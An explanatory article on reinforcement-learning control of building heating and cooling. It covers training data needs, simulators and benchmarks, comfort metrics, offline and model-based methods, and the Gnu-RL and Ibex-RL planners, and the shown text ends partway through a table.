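# Reinforcement-learning controllers for building and campus energy: sample needs, transfer between buildings, and reward design

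## What does a reinforcement-learning controller in a building do?

A reinforcement-learning controller for a building is software that learns by trial and error how to run the heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) equipment. Every few minutes it reads the building's sensors and adjusts a handful of settings, such as the temperature of the hot water or the opening of an air damper. It then receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome, usually based on a mix of energy use and lost comfort. The software gradually shifts towards settings that have produced higher rewards. Its policy is the rule it learns for turning sensor readings into settings. The same method can run a campus's shared plants and storage.

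Buildings account for around 30% of global energy demand, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *How and where is energy used?*, and space and water heating account for about 70% of the energy used in homes in advanced economies. The *Global Status Report* for 2025–2026, from GlobalABC and the UN Environment Programme, gives 28% for buildings and construction together, evidently because it defines the sector differently. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2024) reports that HVAC equipment uses 40–60% of the energy in buildings and that almost all of it runs as it did 30 years ago. Despite decades of research, the industry has not widely adopted any better control method. Learned controllers bring their own difficulties because they need a great deal of experience, a policy that works in one building often fails in the next, and a controller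 rewarded for saving energy can leave occupants too cold.

### The equipment and the controls it already has

An office or college building usually heats and cools its rooms with air. An air-handling unit mixes air returning from the rooms with fresh air from outside, filters it, passes it over a heating coil and a cooling coil, and blows it through ducts. Each zone (one or more rooms under a single thermostat) has a terminal box with a damper that controls how much air enters, and often a small hot-water coil to reheat it. Boilers, chillers or heat pumps supply the hot and cold water. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-storey building at the British Columbia Institute of Technology as its running example. The building has ten air-handling units, one of which serves six classrooms and an office area.

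The number of things a controller must adjust grows quickly with the size of the building. In *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026), a contest on simulated offices, the controller has three continuous settings per air-handling unit (supply-air temperature, duct pressure and the share of air that recirculates), two for the hot-water system and two per zone (the damper and the reheat valve). Each air-handling unit and the hot-water system also has an on/off switch. A building with two air-handling units and 15 zones therefore has 38 continuous settings and three switches. Only the damper and the reheat valve act on a single zone, because every zone on an air-handling unit receives air at the same temperature.

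Simple feedback handles most of this control today. An on/off thermostat starts the heating at one temperature and stops it at a slightly higher one, so the room temperature swings by at least 1.1 °C, according to design guidance cited in a review by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues. A proportional-integral (PI) loop holds the room closer to its target temperature, or setpoint, by adjusting a valve or damper based on the present error and the error accumulated so far. The setpoint usually comes from a timetable. One test facility in the review heats to 21 °C from 07:00 to 22:00 and to 15.6 °C at night, with supply air at 12.8 °C all year. Ventilation can follow a similarly simple rule. Another installation opens its dampers to 45% when carbon dioxide is at or below 750 parts per million (ppm), to 70% between 750 and 900 ppm, and fully above 900 ppm.

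Controllers of this kind are reactive. They follow fixed rules or feedback loops without forecasting or learning, though they are not always crude. The reactive baseline in *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) combines PI loops in each zone with "trim and respond" logic, which nudges the supply-air temperature towards the end that is cheaper to run and steps it back when zones signal that they cannot keep up. A learned policy has to beat something like this to be worth installing, and beating a badly set timetable is a much easier test.

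A policy can connect to a building's existing controls at several levels. Some policies only retune the gains of a PI loop. Others choose setpoints and schedules for the existing loops to track, which requires only that outside software can write to the setpoints. Some designs pair the policy with a planning controller, and the most invasive remove the loop and let the policy drive valves, fans and dampers directly. Goldfeder and colleagues' Control Suite has the policy choose two setpoints, the temperature of the hot water and the temperature of the supply air. Their contest extends control down to individual dampers, so its simulator enforces ventilation minimums (dampers at least 10% open, at most 70% of the air recirculated) to prevent a policy from saving energy by shutting off the air.

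### A house with one temperature

Much of what makes building control hard already shows up in a model with one temperature and one heater:

C dT/dt = Q − UA (T − T_out)

Here T is the indoor temperature, T_out the outdoor temperature and Q the heat that the equipment delivers, in kilowatts. The heat capacity C is 10 kWh/K, so 10 kWh of heat warms the house by one kelvin if none escapes. The loss coefficient UA is 0.2 kW/K, so the house loses 0.2 kW for every kelvin it is warmer than the outside air. The time constant, C/UA, is 50 hours. In that time, the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures shrinks by about 63% if the house is unheated. A heat pump supplies up to 6 kW of heat. Its coefficient of performance (COP) is 3, meaning it delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity, so it draws 2 kW at full power.

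When it is 0 °C outdoors and 20 °C inside, the house loses 0.2 × 20 = 4 kW. At full power the heat pump supplies 6 kW of heat, which leaves 6 − 4 = 2 kW to warm the house. With a heat capacity of 10 kWh/K, the house warms by 0.2 K an hour. With the heat pump off, it cools by 0.4 K an hour at first, twice as fast as it can warm up.

Now suppose a timetable lowers the setpoint from 20 °C to 16 °C between 23:00 and 07:00. The house cools only to 17.0 °C by 07:00, so the heat pump stays off all night. The loop then runs the heat pump at full power, but the house takes almost 13 hours to get back to 20 °C, which leaves the occupants chilly for much of the day. Over the 21 hours from 23:00 to nearly 20:00, the setback saves 2.0 kWh of the 27.9 kWh of electricity that a steady 20 °C would have used.

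The model leaves out heat from the sun, people and appliances, which Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues include in their version of the equation. It also holds the COP constant, though a real heat pump's COP falls as the weather gets colder or the water gets hotter. It uses one temperature for the air, walls and floor, though in a real house the air responds within minutes and a concrete floor takes hours.

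### How to measure comfort

The commonest yardstick is a comfort band, a range of indoor temperature that counts as acceptable at a given time. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, centre theirs on 22.5 °C and let it reach between 0.5 and 3 K either side while people are at home, and between 3 and 10 K otherwise. With a lower limit L and an upper limit U, the violation at any moment is

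c = max(0, L − T) + max(0, T − U),

which is zero inside the band. Adding it up over time gives kelvin-hours (K h): one kelvin outside the band for one hour is 1 K h. If the band for the house above starts at 20 °C from 07:00, its slow morning costs about 18 K h.

Kelvin-hours are easy to compute but can be misleading. Eight hours at 1 K too cold score the same as two hours at 4 K too cold, though few people would call those equally bad. Averaging across zones also hides how uneven the discomfort is. BOPTEST, a widely used test framework for building controllers, reports discomfort per zone. *Core KPI Specification and Calculation*, from the International Building Performance Simulation Association (IBPSA), the organization behind the framework, defines this as the total over all zones divided by the number of zones. A building with nine comfortable zones and one with 30 K h of discomfort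 therefore scores only 3 K h per zone.

An older measure tries to predict what people will feel. The Danish engineer P. O. Fanger combined air temperature, radiant temperature, humidity, air speed, clothing and activity into a predicted mean vote (PMV), on a scale from −3 for cold to +3 for hot. A second formula, which the standard ISO 7730 sets out, turns the vote into the predicted percentage of dissatisfied occupants (PPD):

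PPD = 100 − 95 exp(−0.03353 PMV⁴ − 0.2179 PMV²)

At a neutral vote, 5% of people are still predicted to be dissatisfied. The figure rises to about 10% at half a point either way and about 26% at a full point. The index accounts for more than a temperature band does, but it needs inputs that few buildings measure, above all what people are wearing and doing, so simulation studies generally have to assume them. In *CityLearn v2*, Nweye, Kaspar and colleagues (2024) object that the model does not capture the preferences and habits of people in their own homes, and they propose using records of when residents override their thermostats.

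None of these measures detects stale air, so a controller can score well on temperature and still do badly on air quality. IBPSA has a separate indicator for air quality, which adds up how far the carbon dioxide concentration exceeds a threshold over time, in ppm-hours.

### Planning with a model, or learning without one

The setback went wrong because the controls did not plan ahead for 07:00. Model predictive control (MPC) explicitly plans ahead. At each step, it estimates the building's current state and uses forecasts of weather and occupancy to search for the sequence of heating decisions that costs least over the coming hours while keeping the predicted temperature in the band. It carries out only the first decision, then solves the problem again with new measurements.

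In the one-zone house, such a planner would be able to turn the heat pump off at 23:00 as long as it restored full power by about 01:50. The temperature would dip to 18.9 °C during the night and reach 20 °C at 07:00. This would save only 0.3 kWh, compared with 2.0 kWh for the crude setback, but would cause no violation in the morning.

MPC needs a model of the building. Liebeskind and colleagues use MPC in a simulated house in Brussels, with a model that tracks five temperatures linked by six thermal resistances. They fitted the model to data from two weeks of operation, and over the following two weeks it predicted the zone temperature with a typical error of 0.25 K. The controller plans 24 hours ahead in 15-minute steps, using exact forecasts, which no real installation can count on. Somebody also has to build and calibrate such a model for every building, which is one reason MPC remains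 rare outside research.

Reinforcement learning aims for the same foresight without needing such a model when it chooses an action. Formally, it treats control as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. A building's state is everything that affects what happens next, including the temperature of every wall and floor slab, the water in the pipes, the weather and where people are. Most of this is hidden from the controller, which receives only an observation, a list of sensor readings and other known quantities. Two houses with the same air temperature can behave quite differently an hour later if one has a warm floor and the other a cold one. Designers try to make up for the missing information by adding recent measurements, the time of day and forecasts to the observation.

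In Liebeskind and colleagues' study, the observation has 27 numbers: the distances to the two comfort limits; the time of day and of the week; the previous action; and the outdoor temperature, sunshine and comfort limits, both now and at four points up to 12 hours ahead. The action is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of the heat pump's compressor for the next 15 minutes. The reward is minus the energy used, minus a weight times the comfort violation. Researchers count experience in transitions, each made up of an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation. At 15-minute steps, a building produces 96 transitions a day.

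What the policy should maximise is not the next reward but the discounted return,

G_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …,

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and 15-minute steps, a reward 25 hours away still counts for about 37% of an immediate one. This sum is how a warm house at 07:00 can make it worthwhile to spend electricity at 02:00.

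To find such a policy, many methods learn an action value Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible outcomes, and the maximum is taken over the next action a′. The equation lets software learn from single transitions. The software compares its old estimate with the reward it received plus its estimate for the next state, then corrects the old estimate by part of the difference. In practice, it uses the observation in place of the hidden state. A neural network called the critic stores the estimates, and a second network, the actor, holds the policy.

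Four algorithms turn up constantly in this literature:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) runs its current policy for a while, makes the actions that went better than expected more likely, limits how far one update can move the policy, and then discards the data. Methods that learn only from the current policy's own experience are on-policy.
- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) keeps old transitions in a memory and learns from them repeatedly, which makes it off-policy. Its actor outputs one definite action, the one its critic rates highest, and random noise supplies the exploration.
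- SAC (soft actor-critic), also off-policy, learns a spread of actions and earns a bonus for keeping that spread wide, and it trusts the lower of two critics to avoid wishful estimates.
- TQC (truncated quantile critics) builds on SAC with critics that predict a whole distribution of returns, and drops the most optimistic part before learning from it.

### Simulators and benchmarks

Trial and error in an occupied building means cold rooms and wasted energy, so most training happens in simulation. The usual physics engine is EnergyPlus, from the US Department of Energy, which calculates in detail how heat moves through a given building and its equipment under given weather. EnergyPlus was designed for long uninterrupted runs, but a learning algorithm needs to interrupt the run and act every few minutes. *Sinergym* (Campoy-Nieves, Manjavacas and colleagues, 2024) makes this possible with a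 Python library that wraps EnergyPlus in Gymnasium, the standard interface for reinforcement learning. The library includes 87 ready-made environments, based on four buildings with varied weather and settings.

BOPTEST runs detailed building models, mostly written in the modelling language Modelica, and scores every controller over set test periods with the same indicators, including the discomfort and air-quality measures above. *IBPSA Project 2 BOPTEST* (Zanetti, Blum and colleagues, 2025) reports eight test cases in version 0.7.1 and five more in development. The experiments in *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (2026) use version 0.9.0. The Brussels house is one of the test cases. It has 192 m² of floor area, a family of five, and a 15 kW heat pump that heats the house through the floor and cannot cool it.

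CityLearn simulates a district of buildings with batteries, thermal storage, solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars, and tests how well a controller can coordinate them. To keep the simulation fast, Nweye and colleagues treat each building as a single zone and predict its temperature with a neural network trained on simulated data instead of solving the physical equations. Percentage savings in CityLearn and BOPTEST are therefore not directly comparable, even if the studies used the same baseline.

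Newer benchmarks are designed for variety. The Smart Buildings Control Suite includes recorded data from 11 North American buildings, a lightweight simulator that advances in five-minute steps, and a neural-network building model with some physics built in. Goldfeder and colleagues report that one technician set up the simulator for a two-floor building with 173 devices in under three hours. In the contest based on the suite, entrants train on six simulated buildings and are scored on six unseen ones, with weather from five other stations.

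Building2Building is the largest of these collections, with 6,000 EnergyPlus environments, 1,000 for each of six building types. The buildings range from single-zone houses with two settings to medium-sized offices with 36. Taboga and colleagues score a policy by dividing its return by the return of their reactive controller on the same building. Both returns are negative because they are sums of penalties, so a policy that scores below 1 outperforms the reactive controller.

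## Why does such a controller need so much experience to learn?

Published training runs cover decades of building time. Liebeskind and colleagues trained each learned controller for the Brussels house on 1.2 million 15-minute transitions, or about 34 years. The Building2Building team gave PPO 5 million five-minute steps on each test building, or about 47.5 years. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues used 200 simulated heating seasons for a house in Madrid, each running from 15 November to 15 March. Together, these seasons contain about 66 years of heating, but a real house would need 200 years to go through them because it has one a year.

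Researchers chose these training lengths, and a usable policy may appear much sooner. When Liebeskind and colleagues tuned their algorithms, they began dropping the weaker candidates after 100,000 transitions, a little under three years. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which controllers needed 20 to 50 days to reach an acceptable policy, or only 1,920 to 4,800 transitions at 15-minute steps. An acceptable policy is a much less demanding standard than the best an algorithm can learn, which probably explains much of the gap. Manjavacas and colleagues still consider 20 to 50 days too long for a controller to learn while running a building.

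### Slow buildings and late rewards

In the one-zone house from the first section, the comfort band starts at 07:00. If the controller runs the heat pump at full power for one 15-minute step at 02:00 instead of leaving it off, it immediately uses 0.5 kWh of electricity and puts 1.5 kWh of heat into the house, which warms it by 0.15 K. Because the time constant is 50 hours, about 90% of that warmth is still there at 07:00, when it first reduces the comfort penalty.

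The cost is therefore immediate, but the benefit comes 20 decisions later, mixed with the effects of the other 19 decisions and of the weather. If the outdoor air is 1.5 K colder than usual during those five hours, the additional heat loss roughly cancels the heat that the extra step added. The learner needs many nights to tell whether a good result came from its decision or from mild weather.

The way a critic learns adds to the delay. In the simplest form of the update, an unexpected result at 07:00 corrects the estimate for 06:45, a later update passes part of that correction on to 06:30, and so on back through the night. With longer steps, a correction needs fewer updates to reach the same earlier hour. In the underfloor-heating study, Manjavacas and colleagues had the controller act every 30 minutes so that the effects of its actions would be observable. They also tried intervals as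 short as five minutes and found no substantial improvement, while frequent switching risked wearing out the compressor. However, longer steps produce less data, since a building yields 48 half-hour transitions a day, compared with 288 five-minute ones.

The discount factor involves a similar compromise. A low value makes learning easier because fewer future rewards matter, but it can also give the next morning's rewards too little weight in decisions made at night. Building2Building's PPO used 0.98 with five-minute steps, so a reward five hours away counted for 30% of an immediate one and a reward 25 hours away for 0.2%. Liebeskind and colleagues searched over values from 0.97 to 0.999 with 15-minute steps. At 0.999, a reward 25 hours away still counts for 90%. The best value in their search varied with the algorithm and with the weight on comfort.

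### Heat that no sensor sees

Suppose the floor of the house passes 1 kW to the room for every kelvin it is warmer than the air. With the room at 20 °C, a floor at 23 °C delivers 2 kW more than a floor at 21 °C. That difference is a third of the heat pump's full output, but the thermostat reads 20 °C in both cases. A learner given only the thermostat reading has to average over these different results, which takes more data.

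The learners in the Brussels house had this problem because their inputs included no past measurements and no temperatures for the building's mass or the heat pump's condenser. The MPC in the same study used a filter to estimate those temperatures from its measurements.

Giving the policy a memory is an obvious remedy, but the policy then has to learn how to use it. In a preliminary study on a simulated five-zone house in Stockholm, Manjavacas and colleagues tried a recurrent version of PPO, whose network carries information from one step to the next. It was less stable than the other algorithms early in training. In the two harder control tasks, it finished with an average reward of −0.59, compared with between −0.32 and −0.39 for plain PPO, SAC and TQC. This result comes from one implementation on one house, but it suggests that adding memory won't by itself reduce the need for experience.

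### One winter a year

Counting transitions overstates how much experience a controller has, because consecutive transitions are nearly identical. A 120-day heating season contains 5,760 half-hour steps but lasts only about 58 times the house's 50-hour time constant. It may include one severe cold spell or none.

The 34 years of training in the Brussels house were less varied than 34 real years would be, because the test case includes only one year of weather. The training replayed parts of that year repeatedly, although each seven-day episode had its own comfort limits. Liebeskind and colleagues also left out 94 summer days, when the house needs almost no heating and the controller has little to learn. A real building would need 46 years to collect 12,500 days of experience from the other 271 days of each year.

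A controller in a real building can learn only from the winter weather that occurs, but a simulation can add some variety. In the underfloor-heating study, Manjavacas and colleagues added random disturbances to the temperature, humidity, wind and sunshine in their weather files. They also gave each zone's setpoint a 5% chance of changing at every step.

### Many settings, one reward

In a building with many zones, the controller usually receives a single reward for all of them. If it changes 20 dampers at once and the reward improves, the reward doesn't show which dampers were responsible. When all the settings affect the reward about equally, the data needed to isolate the effect of one grows roughly in proportion to the number of settings. The number of possible combinations grows far faster. The building with 38 continuous settings in the first section would have about 10¹⁸ combinations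 even if each setting could only be low, medium or high. A neural network doesn't have to try them all, because it can generalise from similar ones, but it must learn which ones are similar.

The Stockholm study compared three versions of the task in the same house. In the first, the controller set only the temperature of the heating water; in the second, it only opened and closed the valves of individual rooms; in the third, it did both. The controller learned more slowly in the two versions with valves, which Manjavacas and colleagues attributed to the larger number of settings. They doubled the training from 100 seasons to 200 for the bigger house in Madrid.

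However, size alone does not determine how well a controller performs. In summer, Building2Building's PPO did much better relative to the reactive controller in medium-sized offices, which have up to 36 settings, than in single-zone houses, which have two.

### Exploration that occupants feel

A controller that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. A new policy that picks the heat pump's output at random between zero and full power will average 3 kW, which keeps the example house at only 15 °C when it is 0 °C outdoors. The occupants would live in a cold house while the controller gathered its first useful data.

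A controller that explores more gently learns less. Suppose it follows a sensible policy and adds random noise of about 10% of full power, redrawn every 15 minutes. The house averages out most of the noise, which typically shifts the indoor temperature by only 0.15 K. The controller therefore learns almost nothing about what happens at 17 °C or how long the house takes to recover. To learn the consequences of cold mornings, it has to cause some or get the information elsewhere, for example by imitating the existing controls or learning a model from recorded data.

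### Keeping old data or throwing it away

The amount of experience needed also depends on the algorithm, because some algorithms learn much more from each transition. In Building2Building, PPO collects 9,408 transitions (672 steps from each of 14 parallel simulations), trains on them five times and then discards them. A single real building would need almost 33 days to produce one such batch, so PPO would update the policy only about once a month. The full training run uses about 530 batches.

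In the Brussels study, by contrast, the off-policy SAC with a comfort constraint made one update per transition and drew 256 stored transitions for each update, so it used each transition about 256 times on average, compared with five for PPO.

Manjavacas's group observed this faster learning in both of its comparisons. In the underfloor-heating study, SAC and TQC learned fastest, and PPO needed substantially more data to reach comparable performance. In the 2024 comparison, the group trained SAC, PPO and TD3 (a more stable descendant of DDPG) for 20 simulated years each on a five-zone office and a two-zone data centre, in three climates. SAC converged early in both buildings, while PPO took longer in the office.

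The difference in final performance is smaller. When the controller in the Stockholm house set only the water temperature, PPO finished with an average reward of −0.32, between SAC's −0.31 and TQC's −0.37. Off-policy learning can also be unreliable. TD3 learned quickly in the office but ended up no better than PPO, and in the data centre it was unstable at first but later overtook the others. Manjavacas and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, so some of these rankings could be due to chance.

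In the office, none of the three algorithms beat the rule-based controller, which only switched between summer and winter setpoints. In the data centre, TD3 achieved a better reward than the rules in every climate by saving power while allowing more temperature violations.

### What 47 years of practice achieved

Building2Building tests more broadly whether a large training budget is enough. PPO was trained separately on each of eight test buildings per type, in winter and in summer, on four tasks. The tasks combine a constant or occupancy-dependent setpoint with a reward that either includes an energy penalty or does not. This gives 32 comparisons per building type in each season. A score below 1 means PPO performed better.

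| Building type | Winter: PPO wins | Winter: median score by task | Summer: PPO wins | Summer: median score by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-family house | 32 of 32 | 0.09–0.29 | 5 of 32 | 1.02–3.63 |
| Fast-food restaurant | 20 of 32 | 0.26–0.94 | 8 of 32 | 1.11–1.27 |
| Warehouse | 15 of 32 | 0.92–1.34 | 2 of 32 | 1.88–2.56 |
| Medium office | 13 of 32 | 0.72–2.80 | 23 of 32 | 0.30–1.65 |
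| Small office | 7 of 32 | 0.95–2.09 | 11 of 32 | 0.47–1.89 |
| Stand-alone shop | 0 of 32 | 1.97–2.43 | 2 of 32 | 2.29–2.98 |

PPO won 138 of the 384 comparisons, or 36%. With the same settings, it beat the reactive controller in every house in winter but lost in most of them in summer. With a constant setpoint and no energy penalty, its median score in the houses was 0.09 in winter and 3.23 in summer. In the medium offices, it won all eight summer comparisons on both tasks with occupancy-based setpoints, but lost all eight winter comparisons with a constant setpoint and no energy penalty.

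These losses are surprising because the reactive controller is one possible way of running the building, so a learner that had fully learned the task should at least match it. However, the reactive controller's PI loops accumulate past errors, while PPO's network has no memory of its own. PPO also won fewer comparisons with the energy penalty (64 of 192) than without it (74 of 192), although the penalty should have favored PPO because the reactive controller does not account for energy.

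The comparison wasn't perfectly even, though. The team tuned the reactive controller on the test buildings themselves, with separate parameters for each combination of building type and climate zone, while PPO used one set of training parameters everywhere. Better tuning might have fixed PPO's poor results in the shops. However, all eight houses share a climate zone and therefore one set of reactive parameters. The team attributes the reactive controller's worst results to shared parameters and notes that small buildings with little thermal mass are especially sensitive to them. Some of PPO's winter wins in the houses may therefore be due to poor tuning of the reactive controller.

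The final scores cannot show whether PPO needed more experience or had settled on a poor policy that more experience would not fix. Even 47 years of training in the same building where it was tested did not guarantee that it would beat a tuned set of rules.

### If simulation is cheap, does it matter?

Nobody has to wait 34 years to train a controller for a building that already has a fast and accurate simulator. Liebeskind and colleagues ran 128 simulated houses in parallel and completed each training run in 10 to 13 minutes on one Nvidia H100, a processor built for data centres. Building2Building's simulator takes 0.02 to 0.41 milliseconds per step, depending on the building type, so five million steps take about 2 to 34 minutes on a single process, excluding network updates.

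However, the reported training run is only a small part of what researchers simulate. Liebeskind and colleagues searched for the best learning rate, discount factor and other training parameters separately for each algorithm and comfort weight. Each search had 128 trials, each training three learners with different random seeds. If every learner ran for just the 100,000 transitions before the first cut, one search used 38.4 million transitions, or about 1,100 years of building time. The study needed 28 such searches. The chosen parameters also varied widely. SAC's best learning rate, for example, differed by a factor of about 15 between comfort weights, so a new weight may well require a new search, even in the same house.

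Someone also has to supply the simulator. Goldfeder and colleagues complain that most current algorithms depend on proprietary data or on simulations that are hard to configure. Liebeskind and colleagues had to rewrite the Brussels test case in JAX, a library for fast numerical computing, before they could train on it in parallel. Fast simulation makes retraining easy, but it doesn't reveal errors in the simulator. In the Madrid house, two of the readings that the controller had used in simulation were unavailable, so Manjavacas and colleagues had to retrain it. They later revised the simulated humidity and sunshine, and extended the building model to include steam drifting from showers into neighbouring rooms.

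Needing a good simulator also weakens the argument that reinforcement learning avoids modelling the building. The MPC in the Brussels house used a model fitted to two weeks of data, or 1,344 time steps. The learners had about 900 times as much experience, in a copy of the house that matched the original to within 0.054 K. Once trained, a policy chose its next action in 22 microseconds, compared with about four seconds for the MPC, but both were fast enough because decisions were 15 minutes apart.

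Simulation cannot speed up learning from the real building once the controller is installed. At 15-minute steps, a year of operation yields 35,040 transitions, about 3% of what each learner in the Brussels study received. If the owner replaces the windows or a new tenant keeps different hours, the controller can collect data about the change no faster than that.

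## How can the amount of learning in the real building be cut?

One option is to give the controller a very small task. In a 2016 trial in Leuven, Belgium, the controller could only turn the cooling in a test room on or off. It learned from 15 days of interaction and then ran a three-day test. It shifted cooling towards the hours when the solar panels were producing, so the reward for a good decision probably arrived the same day. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) lists four earlier trials in homes. Only the Leuven controller started with no training; the other three were trained in a simulator first.

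Goldfeder and colleagues consider training directly in a real building impractical for larger tasks. Most methods instead learn first from a simulator, old records, the controls already in place or the physics of heat flow.

### Practising in a simulator first

In pre-training, the policy makes its early mistakes in a simulation before it controls the real equipment. Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, tried this in a 60 m² office cell at a test facility in Berkeley, California, where mannequins gave off heat in place of people. Their simulator combined a model of the cooling equipment with a thermal model like that of the one-zone house, plus a second temperature for the building's mass. After they calibrated it on measurements from July and August 2023, its typical error in room temperature was 0.54 K, about as large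 as the 0.5 K margin above the setpoint that their reward allowed.

The policy was a deep Q-network (DQN), which has a critic but no actor and picks the highest-rated option from a fixed list. Guo and colleagues gave it only four options at a time because training had become very difficult with more. Training converged after 400–500 episodes using weather from four selected days.

The policy then ran the real cell for nine days. On the seven mild days it used 16.8% less energy than the rule-based controller, after adjustment for outdoor temperature, by drawing in cool outdoor air and letting the chilled water run warmer. The rule-based controller kept the outdoor-air damper at 20% throughout the working day, so a simple rule for opening the damper in cool weather might have achieved some of this saving.

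The policy had almost no advantage on hot days. On one hot day, it left the chilled water too warm while the room overheated, until a safety rule lowered the water temperature an hour later. Guo and colleagues suspect that the training included too little hot weather, that the simulator rarely produced the conditions the policy met that day, and that the training was unstable.

Choosing training weather more deliberately could help with the first of these problems. In *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control*, Jang, Yan and colleagues (2024) search for weather in which the critic's estimates are uncertain. They repeat each estimate several times, randomly switching off parts of the critic's network, and measure how much the results vary. They then adjust the simulated weather step by step to increase that variation, within fixed limits and with a penalty for straying far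 from normal conditions. They report a better balance of energy and comfort in a simulated five-zone building than earlier methods of choosing training conditions achieved.

The algorithm also affects how much simulated training a policy needs. In a second comparison, entirely in simulation, Guo and colleagues had a DQN choose among 48 combinations of fan speed, damper opening and water temperature. The DQN took about 300 episodes to find a good strategy. DDPG, which sets the same three quantities as continuous values, needed fewer than 40.

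Pre-training can work in real buildings. In a 30-day trial in Dübendorf, Switzerland, listed by Mulayim and colleagues, a controller trained in a neural-network simulator saved 26–32% of the energy. The main drawback is still that someone has to build a simulator for every house.

### Learning from old records

Many buildings already record temperatures, setpoints and energy use. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on these records without trying new actions in the building, so exploration does not affect the occupants. *Machine Learning for Smart and Energy-Efficient Buildings* (2022), a survey, describes work that combines logs with simulations so that a controller starts with a usable policy.

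A log contains only what the old controller did. If a thermostat has held the one-zone house at 20 °C every night for ten years, the log has 87,600 hourly transitions, but none of them shows what happens when the heat pump stops at 23:00 and restarts at 01:50. The critic will still estimate the value of that action by extrapolating from the actions in the log.

The policy picks the action with the highest estimated return, so errors in these estimates bias it toward overvalued actions. Suppose the thermostat's usual action has a return of −10, and 20 actions that never appear in the log each have a true return of −12. If the critic's estimates for those 20 have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2, the highest will be about −8.3 on average. The policy will then usually choose an action that looks better than the thermostat's but is actually worse. The Bellman equation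 also carries the inflated value back to earlier hours, so the decisions leading up to that action are overvalued too. A learner in the building would correct the estimate after trying the action and getting a poor reward, but an offline learner cannot try it.

Offline methods usually lower the value estimates for actions missing from the log, or penalise the policy for departing from the log. Both approaches make the policy safer but limit how much it can improve on the old controller. More data of the same kind does not remove this limit, so a short log of varied operation can be more useful than a long log of repetitive operation.

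### Copying the existing controls, then improving on them

Imitating the existing controller requires less data, because the policy only learns to predict the action that controller took in each situation and does not have to estimate distant rewards. A few weeks of records can be enough if the controller is simple. The policy should then perform about as well as the existing controller at first, and online learning can improve it.

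The copy is never exact, however, and if it heats slightly too little, the house drifts to temperatures that are rare in the log, where the policy has few examples to follow. Imitation also copies the old controller's faults, so any saving has to come from later tuning, which still happens with people in the building.

### Learning the physics and planning with it

Model-based reinforcement learning uses data to learn how the building responds, then plans with that model. It needs less data because there is little to learn. In the one-zone house, the only unknowns are the loss coefficient UA and the heat capacity C. If the house needs 4 kW to stay at 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside, then UA is 4/20 = 0.2 kW/K. If it cools at 0.4 K an hour when the heating stops, then C is 4/0.4 = 10 kWh/K. With perfect sensors and no sun, a few hours of data would be enough.

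A neural network can represent more complicated behaviour, but Mulayim and colleagues note that it typically needs much more data and is harder to interpret. An inaccurate model of any kind leads to bad plans. If a planner's model has a UA of 0.16 instead of 0.2, the planner will restart the heat pump at about 02:50 instead of 01:50, and without replanning the house will be at 19.4 °C at 07:00. MPC's regular replanning partly compensates for such an error.

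### Gnu-RL and Ibex-RL: a planner with adjustable parts

In 2019, Chen, Cai and Bergés combined imitation, planning and online learning in Gnu-RL. They called it "precocial", after animals that can walk soon after birth. Its policy solves a small MPC problem, and learning changes the building model used in that problem.

This works because software can calculate how the best plan changes with each parameter. The best plan satisfies a set of equations, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold only when no small permitted change would lower the cost. Differentiating these equations gives the sensitivity of each planned action to each parameter, without retracing every step the solver took. This is called differentiable MPC.

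Suppose it is 0 °C outdoors and the old thermostat delivered 4 kW to hold the one-zone house at 20 °C, but a planner with UA set to 0.16 kW/K would deliver only 3.2 kW. Each additional 0.01 kW/K in UA raises the planned heat by 0.2 kW, so increasing UA by 0.04 kW/K makes the planner match the thermostat. Learning adjusts many parameters in the same way, in small steps, using many hours of data at once.

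Gnu-RL used a linear model whose coefficients had no direct physical meaning, and an engineer had to choose the weights in the planner's cost function. Mulayim and colleagues intended to use it in an occupied 208 m² house from the 1920s in West Lafayette, Indiana, but found it unworkable. They attributed this to "practical limitations" but gave little detail. Ibex-RL, their successor to Gnu-RL, uses a physics-based model of the house and learns the cost weights. It also shares its model structure with the MPC in their study, which made the two controllers easier to compare.

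The building model in Ibex-RL extends the one-zone equation:

C dT/dt = (T_m − T)/R_m + (T_out − T)/R_out + COP · P_hp + η P_b + A I

T_m is the temperature of the building's mass, treated here as constant, and R_m is the thermal resistance between the mass and the air. R_out is the resistance to the outdoors, equivalent to 1/UA. P_hp and P_b are the electric power of the heat pump and the backup heater, η is the backup heater's efficiency, I is the strength of the sunshine, and A is the effective area through which sunshine warms the house. Ibex-RL learns six parameters: C, R_m, R_out, T_m, η and A. Mulayim and colleagues supplied the COP as a known function of outdoor temperature.

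The planner chooses 24 hourly values of heating power that minimise the sum of

½ O (T − T_set)² + ½ R_hp P_hp² + ½ R_b P_b²

where T_set is the occupants' setpoint. The three weights O, R_hp and R_b bring the total number of learned parameters to nine. Before installation, Ibex-RL fits all nine together by minimising the average of

(T_next − T*_next)² + λ (P − P*)²

over the log. T_next and P are the recorded next temperature and heating power, and the starred values are what the planner would have predicted and chosen. The first term rewards an accurate building model, while the second rewards a faithful copy of the old controller. After installation, the two groups of parameters learn separately:

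| When | Parameters that change | What drives the change | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
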